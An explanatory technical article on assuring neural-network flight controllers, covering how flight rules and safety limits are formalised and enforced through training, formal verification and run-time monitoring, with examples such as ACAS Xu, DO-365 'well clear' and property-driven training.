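# Keeping a neural-network flight controller within the rules: building the rules in, proving they hold, or monitoring from outside

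## Learned flight controllers and the limits they must keep

A flight controller is the part of an aircraft that turns measurements, such as speed, height and the position of nearby traffic, into commands. It reads the sensors and issues a command, the aircraft moves, and the cycle repeats with new readings. For decades, autopilots have done this with formulas that engineers wrote by hand. A learned controller instead uses a neural network, which is one long formula with thousands of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from data or by trial and error. Such a controller can be compact, fast and good at its job, but it must also obey the rules of the air and stay within the aircraft's physical limits, and nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether it will.

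Learned controllers differ in how much of the flying they do. Some move the control surfaces directly. Others set a course, as a turn rate or a series of waypoints, which a conventional autopilot then follows. A collision-avoidance system on an airliner only advises the pilot which manoeuvre to make.

### Flight rules and safety limits

A flight rule is a legal requirement on how an aircraft is flown. In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations limits small drones to 400 ft above the ground but lets them fly higher near a tall structure. The European Union limits drones in its low-risk "open" category to 120 m from the nearest point of the earth's surface. Flight rules also set right of way. Under 14 CFR 91.113, when two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same height, the one on the other's right has priority. Two aircraft meeting head-on must each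 turn right.

A safety limit is a technical bound whose breach is hazardous whether or not it is illegal. One example is stall speed, below which the wing no longer produces enough lift to carry the aircraft. Stall speed rises by about 40 per cent in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. Minimum separation between aircraft is also a safety limit. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of a near mid-air collision as two aircraft closer than 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally. Those figures reflect the typical size of crewed aircraft, and researchers have since proposed smaller volumes for small drones.

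Traffic rules and safety limits overlap, since right of way exists largely to preserve separation, but an aircraft can break one without the other. For example, a drone at 450 ft over an empty field breaks the law but probably endangers no one, and an aircraft can stall without breaking any traffic rule. A limit is usually a number, but a rule is harder to turn into something a machine can check because it is written as text, with exceptions and phrases like "well clear" that leave the judgement to a pilot.

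### What a network computes and how it gets its weights

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and hands on the result. In most of the networks that matter for this subject, a unit hands on zero whenever its sum is negative; engineers call that a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write one layer as

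$$x_{i+1} = \max(0,\ W_i x_i + b_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, $W_i$ holds the weights and $b_i$ the biases. The final layer omits the cut-off at zero. Its outputs are the network's answer: a turn rate, say, or one score for each possible manoeuvre, of which the controller takes the best. Without the ReLUs the whole stack would collapse into a single linear formula. With them it becomes a patchwork of linear pieces that can bend to fit very complicated functions.

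Supervised training starts from examples with known right answers. The weights begin as random numbers. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error with a loss function, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The choice of loss function can greatly affect the result. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce scores for five pieces of advice: carry on, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly. With ordinary squared error, the network preserved the correct turn in only 72–74 per cent of the states where turning was the right advice, because the best and second-best scores are often so close that a small error can swap their order. A loss function that penalized such errors more heavily raised the figure to 90–94 per cent.

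Reinforcement learning trains a controller without examples of correct actions. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle in which the controller observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy. The designer decides what earns reward, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time, usually counting later rewards for less than immediate ones.

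### A reinforcement-learning controller on a Cessna Caravan

One such controller has flown on a full-size aircraft, a single-engine turboprop called the Cessna 208 Grand Caravan. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the controller, a neural network that steers the Caravan around another aircraft and back onto its route. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and takes eight inputs: the speed and heading of both aircraft, and the distance and angle to the other aircraft and to the point where the Caravan should rejoin its route.

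The network was trained in a simplified two-dimensional simulation, 20 km on a side, which usually started both aircraft on conflicting courses. It lost 100 points for coming within 1,000 m of the intruder, lost 10 for keeping its distance but missing its original route, and earned 100 for keeping its distance and returning to the route. Training took 100 million one-second steps, which is about a million encounters or three years of simulated flying. On the aircraft, software runs the trained network and the simulation forward together and converts the result into 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart. This takes less than 60 milliseconds. The aircraft's existing controller then follows the waypoints.

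This design deducted points for a breach of separation, and the training procedure could trade those points off against others. It ruled out low speed by construction, because the simulated aircraft never flew slower than 50 m/s, although the real one can fly at 31 m/s. It did not include right of way, so in a head-on meeting a left turn earned exactly as many points as a right turn, although 91.113 calls for a right turn.

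In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the system avoided the conflict and got back on route 98 per cent of the time. Most of the failures began with the two aircraft already too close. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the system had perfect information about an intruder that never reacted or changed its plans. Osipychev and colleagues call the number of failures relatively high and write that the system needs an added safety layer. The live demonstration took place in 2021 at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describes a flight demonstration that combined a Boeing network with a safety layer. A backup planner produced its own avoidance plan alongside the network's, and a monitor predicted where each plan would lead and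 selected one.

### Why ordinary avionics assurance does not fit

Aviation has a method that works for conventional software, which Goodloe of NASA's Langley Research Center describes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Engineers write down what the system must do, refine that into a design and then into code, and show at every step which requirement each piece serves. They then test the code against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical programs, DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, calls for tests in which every decision in the code, and every condition inside a decision, takes each of its possible outcomes. This process is meant to find requirements that the code fails to meet and code that does something nobody required.

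Cofer points out that neither a neural network's weights nor the lines of code that run it represent design choices that an engineer could trace back to requirements. The code is a short routine for multiplying and adding, and it stays the same whatever the network has learned. The learned behaviour is in the weights, and a single weight may contribute to thousands of different outputs without corresponding to any one requirement. Testing every line of code doesn't solve the problem. A handful of inputs will execute them all, and Cofer notes that full coverage is so easy to reach that it cannot expose unintended behaviour.

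Goodloe instead traces the difficulty to the specification, a statement of the requirement precise enough to check. Engineers can write one for collision avoidance because they have built such systems by conventional means, but nobody can write one for a network that recognises hummingbirds, where there is only a collection of pictures. Flight control is therefore a more hopeful case than computer vision, though it is still unclear what regulators will accept in place of traceability.

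### ACAS X and its research copies

Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, and most of the research on guarantees for learned flight controllers goes back to it. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the successor to TCAS, which airliners have carried since the 1990s. TCAS follows hand-written if-then rules. As traffic grew denser, it produced too many needless alerts, and its rules were hard to change without side effects, so in the early 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to support a replacement. As Katz and colleagues explain, ACAS X replaces the rules with a very large table that holds a score for every available manoeuvre in each state of an encounter. Because sensors are imprecise, in flight the system averages each manoeuvre's scores over several possible states, weighted by how likely each state is, and picks the manoeuvre with the best average.

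Designers fill the table by computation. They describe an encounter as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$ with a large penalty for collisions and small ones for alerting or reversing an alert. A computer then applies this update until the scores $Q$ settle:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

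The score of an action is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average score of the best action available next, where $\gamma$ can discount the future. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate this score by trial and error, but here the designers supply the probabilities, so the computer can calculate it.

ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, advises climbs and descents. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, adds turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and the size of its horizontal table is a problem. The table uses seven variables to describe an encounter, which gives 120 million states and 600 million scores. It takes up over 2 GB, even after designers reduced the original table by a factor of 180. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note that the latest versions of one current flight management computer have 512 MB of memory.

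Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to imitate the table. It fitted into 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long to give an answer. They removed the delay by replacing it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. In simulation, the first small networks had more near mid-air collisions than the table. After two changes to the training, the networks were marginally safer than the table over 10 million simulated encounters (1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, against 1.47), though they reversed their advice somewhat more often.

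These networks are experimental. The version of ACAS X that standards bodies have approved uses the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues describe compressing the table into a neural network as something researchers have explored. ACAS X is also moving onto uncrewed aircraft. Reliable Robotics recently tested it in staged encounters near a Californian airport, using its own autonomous Caravan, which is unrelated to Boeing's, according to AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026).

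The compressed version was, however, very useful to people who prove things about neural networks, and Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, credit it with setting off a significant body of research. Each benchmark network has five inputs, six layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, with 13,305 weights and biases in total. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes all 45 networks, with ten properties to check.

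Parts of ACAS X are not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer also released two open imitations, HorizontalCAS (HCAS) and VerticalCAS (VCAS).

| System | Advice | States in the table | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu benchmark | 5 turn advisories | 120 million | 45, each with 6 layers of 50 units |
| HCAS | 5 turn advisories | 21.8 million | 40, each with 5 layers of 25 units |
| VCAS | 9 climb or descent advisories | 36.4 million | 9, each with 5 layers of 25 units |

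The VCAS networks compress the table from 1.22 GB to 103 KB and match its advice 94.9 per cent of the time. Much of the later work is meant to determine whether the disagreements in the other 5 per cent are dangerous.

These systems are easy test cases because they have few inputs, their networks are tiny, and the table gives a reference answer at every grid point. The Caravan's network has no such table, so anyone checking its outputs must first define what counts as correct. A technique that works on ACAS Xu may therefore not work on the Caravan's network.

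### Frozen controllers and controllers that keep learning

The Caravan network and the ACAS Xu networks are frozen controllers, meaning that training ended before flight and the weights do not change in service. The Caravan's network did all its learning on the ground. Reinforcement learning can also happen during operation, which is how Goodloe describes it.

Other controllers keep adjusting their weights in flight, usually to cope with damage or faults. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) describes the largest trial of this approach, which NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15B fighter. The first flights used pre-trained networks to estimate how the aircraft responded to its controls. Flights in 2003 added in-flight learning but did not use the results to control the aircraft. From 2006 a learning network helped fly the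 aircraft, both with and without simulated failures. It generally improved pitch control significantly when the simulated failure was structural damage. With faults in the control surfaces, results ranged from slight improvement to a tendency towards roll oscillations in which pilot and aircraft amplify each other's movements. A revised design did much better in 2009, but serious concern remained about unpredictable behaviour, especially with people on board.

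A controller with frozen weights loses that ability to adapt, but test results and proofs about it stay valid. They would no longer apply if the weights changed.

Engineers have three broad ways to keep a learned controller within its rules and limits. They can build the rules into the controller through its training, its structure or a store of corrections. They can verify the controller by proving before flight that it meets a specification for every input in a stated range. Or they can leave the network as it is and add run-time assurance, a simpler, trusted monitor that overrides the network when it is about to break a limit. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality.

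## Turning a flight rule into a constraint a machine can check

Whichever method engineers choose, they must first write the rule in a form a machine can evaluate. That form determines when a training program deducts reward, what a proof establishes and when a monitor intervenes. A height limit takes only a few lines of algebra to translate, but standards committees have worked on right of way for years and their answers still draw objections.

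### A drone under a 120 m ceiling

Take a small drone in the EU's open category, flying over flat ground. If $z$ is its height in metres, the rule is $z \le 120$. Engineers usually rewrite such a rule as a margin,

$$h = 120 - z,$$

which is positive below the ceiling, zero at it and negative above it. A single number then shows whether the drone complies and how much room it has left.

Checking that $h$ is positive isn't enough, because a climbing drone can't stop at once. Suppose it climbs at 5 m/s and can brake at 2.5 m/s². It needs two seconds and 5 m of height to stop. At 118 m it is still legal, but no command can keep it legal, because even under full braking it will peak at 123 m. Tang, Burns and colleagues met the same problem in autopilot software. In *A Compiler Framework for Proactive UAV Regulation Enforcement*, they reject a check that acts only when the drone reaches its limit,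 since momentum may carry it past.

The safe set is the set of states from which some sequence of commands can keep the aircraft within its limits indefinitely. It is smaller than the legal region. When this drone is climbing at speed $v$, the safe set contains only the states in which $z + v^2/5 \le 120$.

A simple way to stay inside the safe set is to make the permitted climb speed shrink with the margin:

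$$v \le a\,h.$$

Control engineers call this a barrier condition. With $a = 0.5$ per second, a drone at 110 m has a margin of 10 m and may climb at up to 5 m/s. At 118 m it may climb at up to 1 m/s, and at 120 m it may not climb at all. The margin shrinks at the climb speed, so the condition prevents it from shrinking faster than $a\,h$. Even at the fastest permitted climb, the margin decays exponentially towards zero without reaching it. Starting from 110 m, the drone would have 3.7 m left after two seconds and about 7 cm after ten.

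The choice of $a$ depends on the aircraft. A drone that follows the limit exactly must slow down at a rate of $a\,v$, which at 5 m/s is 2.5 m/s², the maximum braking for this drone. A larger $a$ would allow climbs that the motors cannot stop in time, and the guarantee would fail. A smaller $a$ would slow the climb more than necessary. With $a = 0.1$, the drone could climb at only 1 m/s from 110 m. The value used here is already cautious, since it leaves 10 m for a stop that takes 5 m.

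The guarantee also depends on $z$ being right. If the altimeter can read 3 m too low, the margin has to be $117 - z$. The legal limit is measured from the ground, so $v$ must include the rate at which the ground height changes as well as the climb rate. A drone in level flight at 15 m/s over a slope that falls one metre in five gains 3 m above the ground every second.

### Rules about time and order

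A margin describes a single moment, but many rules concern what must happen next or in what order. Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, which adds time operators to "and", "or" and "not". The main ones are "always" ($\Box$), "eventually" ($\Diamond$) and "until". In this notation the ceiling becomes $\Box(z \le 120)$.

Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, give an example from a NASA research drone, the Swift, which had to reach 600 ft within 40 seconds of a take-off command:

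$$\Box\big(\text{take-off command} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,40]}\ (\text{altitude} \ge 600)\big).$$

The formula means that whenever a take-off command arrives during the flight, the altitude must reach 600 ft at some point in the next 40 seconds. The same pattern covers a rule that a drone must start a safe landing within 30 seconds when an emergency helicopter enters its airspace. Rules about order use "until". To visit waypoint A, then B, then G, a drone must satisfy $(\lnot B\ \text{until}\ A) \land (\lnot G\ \text{until}\ B)$, which forbids visiting B before A or G before B.

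Without a time bound, no monitor could catch a drone breaking the rule "eventually land", because the drone might still land later.

Some tools calculate both whether a flight satisfies a formula and by how much. This robustness value is positive when the flight complies and negative when it doesn't. For the ceiling, it is the smallest margin $h$ during the flight. Schirmer and colleagues describe how Toyota uses such values to steer simulations towards failures. Patrikar (2025), in *Rethinking the Safety Case for Risk-Aware Social Embodied Intelligence*, instead uses them to steer a learned landing policy towards the traffic pattern at an airfield without a control tower.

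The notation also saves work. Schirmer and colleagues needed six lines in a specialized monitoring language to check that an aircraft starts climbing within a second of a command. The same check in ordinary pseudocode took about forty lines and a separate timer thread. They also note that no single language covers every kind of rule, most of the tools are academic, and few engineers have learned to use them. Every formula also depends on basic statements, such as "an emergency helicopter has entered the airspace", that some other part of the aircraft has to evaluate as true or false.

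### Putting numbers on "well clear"

The phrase "well clear" is much harder to translate. Under 14 CFR 91.113, a pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". Jack, Hardy and Hoffler explain in *Analysis of Influence of UAS Speed Range and Turn Performance on Detect* that an aircraft with no pilot on board to judge this needs a numerical definition. RTCA, a US standards body, provided one in DO-365, its standard for the detect-and-avoid systems that replace a pilot's lookout.

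Under DO-365, a drone has lost well clear when three things are true at once. The two aircraft are within 450 ft of each other vertically. If both fly straight on, they will pass within 4,000 ft horizontally. And a measure of the time remaining, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less:

$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,c},$$

where $r$ is the horizontal distance, $c$ is the speed at which it is shrinking and $D$ is 4,000 ft. Inside 4,000 ft, modified tau counts as zero. For example, two aircraft that meet head-on at the same height, closing at 300 ft per second, lose well clear when they are about 11,850 ft apart, more than two miles. If their courses would take them past each other with 4,500 ft to spare, they don't lose it at all.

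Existing equipment influenced these figures. According to Jack and colleagues, the volume had to be large enough that a drone outside it would not trigger avoidance advice from TCAS in the other aircraft, yet small enough not to interfere with air traffic control. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, so the large volume may be unnecessary for encounters with such aircraft. Chen, Gill and colleagues tested four smaller volumes in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, using a million simulated encounters for each of two classes of drone. For the smaller, slower class, the risk of a near mid-air collision did not differ significantly between the four volumes, or between them and the original. However, the simulated drones had perfect information about the traffic, and real sensors would raise the risk. Chen and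 colleagues preferred the version with no time term, which is a cylinder around the aircraft, because of how it affected alerts.

Small drones have another definition of safe separation. AOPA's *Safe separation defined* reports the figures that a US government research panel chose, subject to further validation, for encounters between small drones and crewed aircraft.

| Encounter | Horizontal | Vertical | Time term |
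|---|---|---|---|
| DO-365, original definition | 4,000 ft predicted miss distance | 450 ft | 35 s |
| Intruder without a transponder, preferred candidate | 2,200 ft | 450 ft | none |
| Small drone and crewed aircraft, panel's proposal | 2,000 ft | 250 ft | none |

The well-clear rule also has a safe set, but its margin is much larger than the distance the drone needs to brake below its ceiling. Jack and colleagues simulated a drone on a collision course with an intruder flying at 170 knots. A drone flying at 100 knots and turning at 3 degrees per second had to start its turn 3.57 nautical miles from the intruder, 11 seconds before it would have lost well clear. Turning four times as fast reduced that distance only to 3.12 nautical miles. Delays in the data link or the pilot's response would increase both distances.

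It is less clear whether these numbers match what the regulation means. RTCA records that members of its own committee were concerned about how usable the DO-365 definition would be. ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, which describes a research project on small drones, states that nobody had yet assessed such distance thresholds as a whole against the right-of-way rules or against what other pilots would accept. A drone could therefore satisfy the inequality and still fly in a way a nearby pilot would not consider well clear.

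### Duties that depend on the other aircraft

Separation depends on positions and speeds, which sensors can measure. A duty to give way can also depend on what the other aircraft is, what it carries and what its pilot intends. Part 108, the proposed US rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, is a complicated example. As the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarizes it, the drone would normally have right of way over a crewed aircraft, but would have to give way if the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position electronically, or was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. The drone would also have to give way in the busy airspace around larger airports (Classes B and C) and over the most densely populated areas.

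This rule is easy to write as a formula, with four conditions joined by "or", but it is harder to determine whether each condition is true. If the drone's receiver has failed, the drone can't distinguish a broadcasting aircraft from one with no transmitter, and it could take the right of way when it should yield. A cautious designer would make the drone give way whenever it is unsure, though this would cause many needless detours. Whether an aircraft is "taking off or landing" also depends partly on the pilot's intention, which the drone has to infer from the aircraft's path.

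More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments on the proposal discussed right of way, and some objected that rules that vary from place to place would be confusing. The FAA reopened the question for comment in January 2026 and asked, among other things, whether the broadcasting devices could warn their users of a fault. The final version was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), so engineers who encode the rule today are working from a draft.

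### Emergencies and conflicting rules

Most flight rules are also subject to a general exception for emergencies. Under 14 CFR 91.3, a pilot facing an emergency that requires immediate action may depart from the rules to the extent the emergency requires. Part 107 gives the remote pilot of a small drone the same power. Neither regulation lists what counts as an emergency, so an engineer has to write that list. If it is too narrow, a drone with a burning battery might have to fly around a closed area even when the only safe landing site lies across it. If it is too broad, reinforcement learning could produce a controller that exploits the exception, because breaking a rule carries no penalty in a state where the rules don't apply.

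Rules can also conflict when there is no general emergency. Suppose the drone is level at 119 m and another aircraft is approaching from slightly below, so that only a climb will avoid it. If the ceiling and the separation limit are both absolute, no command is permitted, so the software needs an instruction for that case.

One solution is to add up penalties, as in the reward for Boeing's Caravan controller, but enough small gains can then outweigh a serious breach. Researchers on self-driving cars have proposed a rulebook instead, which scores how badly a planned path would violate each rule and ranks the rules by priority. The planner compares paths on the highest-ranked rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. If separation ranks above the ceiling, the drone climbs to 127 m, which exceeds the ceiling by 7 m but avoids the collision.

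A strict ranking can have absurd results, though. If more separation always counts as better, the drone will fly 50 m above its ceiling to gain another centimetre of separation. The separation score therefore has to stop improving at some distance, so the engineer again needs a number for "well clear". Somebody also has to decide the order of the rules. The law settles a few cases. For example, 14 CFR 91.123 lets a pilot depart from an air traffic control clearance to follow TCAS advice. But the law doesn't provide a complete ranking, so engineers who write one are making legal judgements.

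### THEMIS: compiling regulations into an autopilot

THEMIS (2024), built by Tang and colleagues, lets a regulator write the rules once instead of repeating this work for every aircraft. The rules are written in a small language with entries for maximum height, maximum speed, closed areas and people to avoid. A compiler combines these rules with the operator's flight plan to produce the autopilot software. It will not compile a plan without a regulation, and it picks a default based on the drone's location. When two regulations apply, the autopilot avoids every area closed by either one and keeps to the lower height and speed limits.

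Tang and colleagues tested the system in a simulator. A fixed-wing drone whose original route crossed three closed areas flew around them all, with no change to its flight plan. Another flew around a stationary person and a moving one. In separate tests, drones stopped climbing before they reached the height limit and stayed within the speed limit, although their flight plans would have broken those limits.

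Tang and colleagues report only a handful of demonstrations and no failure rate. They write that the generated code is guaranteed to comply, but the default height control is a standard feedback controller, and they do not prove that it cannot overshoot. Their person detector counts orange pixels in the camera image, so the rule against flying over people has become a rule to stay 3 m away from orange objects. This is adequate for a simulation but would be useless over a crowd.

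The language also leaves out most of the hard cases. Its height limit is a single number, so it cannot express the Part 107 exception for tall structures. Taking the lower of two limits is a sensible default for prohibitions, but it means a second regulation can never grant a permission that the first one lacks. THEMIS makes simple rules easy to reuse, but it has no entry for right of way, emergencies or priorities.

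### World2Rules: learning rules from accidents

Some safety rules are hard to write down because experts know them mainly from experience. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) tried to recover such rules from data about aircraft on and around runways. A language model read accident and incident reports and turned each one into simple facts, such as "aircraft A was landing on runway R". A model that interprets images did the same for routine traffic. A logic program then searched for rules that covered the dangerous cases and none of the routine ones. Because both models make mistakes, the system discarded reports whose facts fitted no consistent rule, added the rest one at a time, and dropped rules that explained few cases.

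From 300 reports it learned 15 rules. One of them is

```
collision(V0,V1) :- landing_runway(V1,V2), cross_runway(V0,V2)
```

which means that two aircraft are in danger of colliding if one is landing on a runway that the other is crossing. A pilot or a regulator can read that and disagree with it, which is impossible with a network's weights.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 38 runway scenarios, 28 of them real. The scenarios contained 44 dangerous pairs of aircraft and 44 harmless ones. The rules found 39 of the dangerous pairs (88.6 per cent) and raised no false alarms. Their F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 94.0 per cent. Rules written directly by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, scored 70.4 per cent, and a single pass of the logic program without the consistency checks scored 50.8 per cent. More data helped, since the system found only 36.4 per cent of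 the dangerous pairs when it had just ten reports.

The test was easier than real use would be, because people entered the facts for each scenario by hand and the rules were never tested on a misread situation. Experts had also chosen the 13 terms used in the rules, and none of them involves time, so the system cannot learn that a runway becomes safe 30 seconds after an aircraft leaves it. To check that the terms were adequate, Wang and colleagues wrote a set of rules by hand, which classified every case correctly. Learned rules also describe what has gone wrong before, which is different from what the law requires. They could help an engineer find a missing rule, but with five misses in 44 they could not serve as the whole specification.

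### When the translation is wrong

Even experts make mistakes when translating rules into formulas. One requirement in Schirmer and colleagues' paper is that an emergency landing site must always be within one kilometre, but their formula, which uses metres, sets the limit at 200. This error would only restrict where the drone could fly, but it would be just as easy to set the limit too high. Software that checks formulas would accept either error, because the formula would still be well formed.

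The drone's ceiling is a more dangerous example. Suppose an engineer takes $z$ to be height above the take-off point, which is what many drones report. The drone takes off from a hill and flies out over a valley 60 m below. At $z = 110$ it appears to have 10 m to spare, but it is 170 m above the ground and 50 m over the legal limit. A controller trained on this margin will learn to fly there. A proof that $z$ never exceeds 120 will be valid, and a monitor that uses the same $z$ will not intervene. To find the error, somebody has to compare the formula with the regulation or measure the drone's height above the ground independently.

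## The case for building the rules into the controller

The most direct way to use a correct formula for a rule is to build it into the controller, so that the network's own output complies with the rule.

One argument for building the rules into the controller is that it can then plan around them. For example, a drone with a 120 m ceiling may have to get past a 130 m chimney. A controller trained without the ceiling will head straight for the chimney to climb over it, and a monitor that caps its height will leave the drone stuck in front. A controller trained with the ceiling can turn early and fly around the chimney.

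Building known rules into the controller can also make up for some missing training data. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, review ways of adding known rules and physical laws to learned models. They note that data on critical situations are scarce, partly because of cost and partly for ethical reasons. For example, nobody will stage real collisions to produce training data.

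Advocates also want to avoid needing a second system to monitor and correct the controller. Some designs go further and aim to be correct by construction, so that the finished controller cannot give a forbidden answer. Christensen and colleagues favour this approach because no finite set of tests can cover every situation an aircraft might meet. The strength of these arguments depends on the method, and the methods that are easiest to apply offer the weakest guarantees.

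### Penalties and limits on average violations

The simplest way to embed a rule is to deduct reward whenever the controller breaks it. Training then searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) - w\,C(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the average reward per flight, $C$ is the average number of violations and $w$ is the price of one violation.

Boeing's Caravan controller learned in this way, gaining 100 points for a success and losing 10 for a missed route and 100 for coming too close. Under that scheme, a cautious controller that never comes too close but misses its route in one encounter in ten would average 89 points. A bold one that comes too close in one encounter in fifty but otherwise always gets back on route would average 96. Training would favor the bold controller unless the penalty for coming too close exceeded 450 points.

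Engineers usually have to find such weights by hand. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) avoids this with constrained reinforcement learning, which replaces the price with a limit. The engineer chooses an acceptable average $d$, and training maximizes $J(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi) \le d$. A common way to do this is to let the training program adjust the price itself:

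$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. The policy for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, learned to avoid obstacles in a simulator that could calculate how a small change in the policy would change the outcome. It then flew a physical quadrotor without further adjustment.

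A limit on the average still permits rare violations. With $d = 0.01$, a controller that breaks the ceiling on one flight in a hundred satisfies the limit, but a fleet using it for 10,000 flights a day would break the law 100 times daily. Limiting the average number of seconds above the ceiling has the same weakness. An average of 0.1 seconds per flight could mean a 0.1-second overshoot on every flight, or one flight in a thousand that stays too high for 100 seconds.

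The quadrotor work reduces this dilution by replacing the ordinary average with a log-mean-exp,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta c_i}\Big),$$

where $c_i$ is the size of the violation at step $i$. A larger $\beta$ moves the result from the mean towards the worst single step. If one step in 100 has a violation of size 1 and the rest have none, the ordinary mean is 0.01, but with $\beta = 10$ the log-mean-exp is 0.54. Training therefore has a much stronger reason to remove that one violation.

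Setting $d$ to zero would formally forbid even rare violations, but the training program can only estimate $C$ from simulated flights. If 10,000 independent flights contain no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95 per cent confidence), and that figure applies only to conditions like the simulated ones. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) concludes that these methods may perform well in practice but give no formal guarantee, so catastrophic failures can still occur in service.

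### Turning a logical rule into a loss

Reinforcement learning finds violations only where the simulated aircraft happens to go, whereas property-driven training searches for them deliberately. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) start with rules of the form "for every input in this region, the output must satisfy this condition". They translate the condition into a loss that is zero when the output satisfies it and grows as the output gets further from satisfying it.

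In one such translation, called DL2, the condition $t \le t'$ becomes

$$\max(0,\ t - t').$$

At 110 m, the drone's barrier condition limits its climb to 5 m/s, so the loss for a commanded climb of $v$ m/s is $\max(0, v - 5)$. A command of 8 m/s has a loss of 3, and a command of 4 m/s has a loss of zero. Since zero means "satisfied", the loss for "A and B" can be the sum of the two losses, and the loss for "A or B" can be their product, which is zero if either condition holds. "Or" matters because most rules allow more than one action. For example, when an intruder is dangerously close, ACAS Xu may advise a weak or strong turn in either direction, but it must not report that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

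Training then minimizes a mixture of two losses:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mu\,\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta) + (1-\mu)\max_{x' \in R}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary error on a training example, $\ell$ is the loss for breaking the rule, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them. To estimate the maximum, the training program searches the region $R$ for the input that breaks the rule most, starting from random points and repeatedly nudging each one in the direction that increases the violation. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the violation it has found.

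Flinkow and colleagues tested this on a simulated gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. A small network with six inputs moves the drone's centre of mass so that the drone follows a straight descending line. The table shows the results for four properties before and after DL2 training, with error given as a share of the range of possible outputs.

| Property | Satisfied on random inputs | Satisfied on worst inputs found | Error |
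|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 96.9% → 100% | 34.4% → 98.4% | 3.0% → 5.5% |
| Near the line at a suitable pitch: keep the output moderate | 23.4% → 100% | 0% → 95.3% | 3.0% → 8.6% |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% → 100% | 0% → 95.3% | 3.0% → 10.2% |
| Near the line: respond smoothly to small changes | 57.8% → 100% | 0% → 71.9% | 3.0% → 15.4% |

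Without the extra loss, the network imitated its training data closely but broke most of the properties. Property-driven training greatly improved its compliance but made it two to five times less accurate. Another translation, based on fuzzy logic, raised the worst-input figure for the last property to 93.8 per cent, but with an 18 per cent error.

Random testing would have found no violations in any of the four retrained networks, but the search found violations in all of them. A better search might find more. The test also appears to have been small, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/64.

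The rules themselves need checking too. As printed, the third property applies only when one component of the drone's velocity is below −0.3 m/s, but that component ranges from 0.97 to 3.49 m/s. The other component's range includes −0.3, so this is probably a misprint. But if the code contained the same error, the property would apply only to states the drone never reaches.

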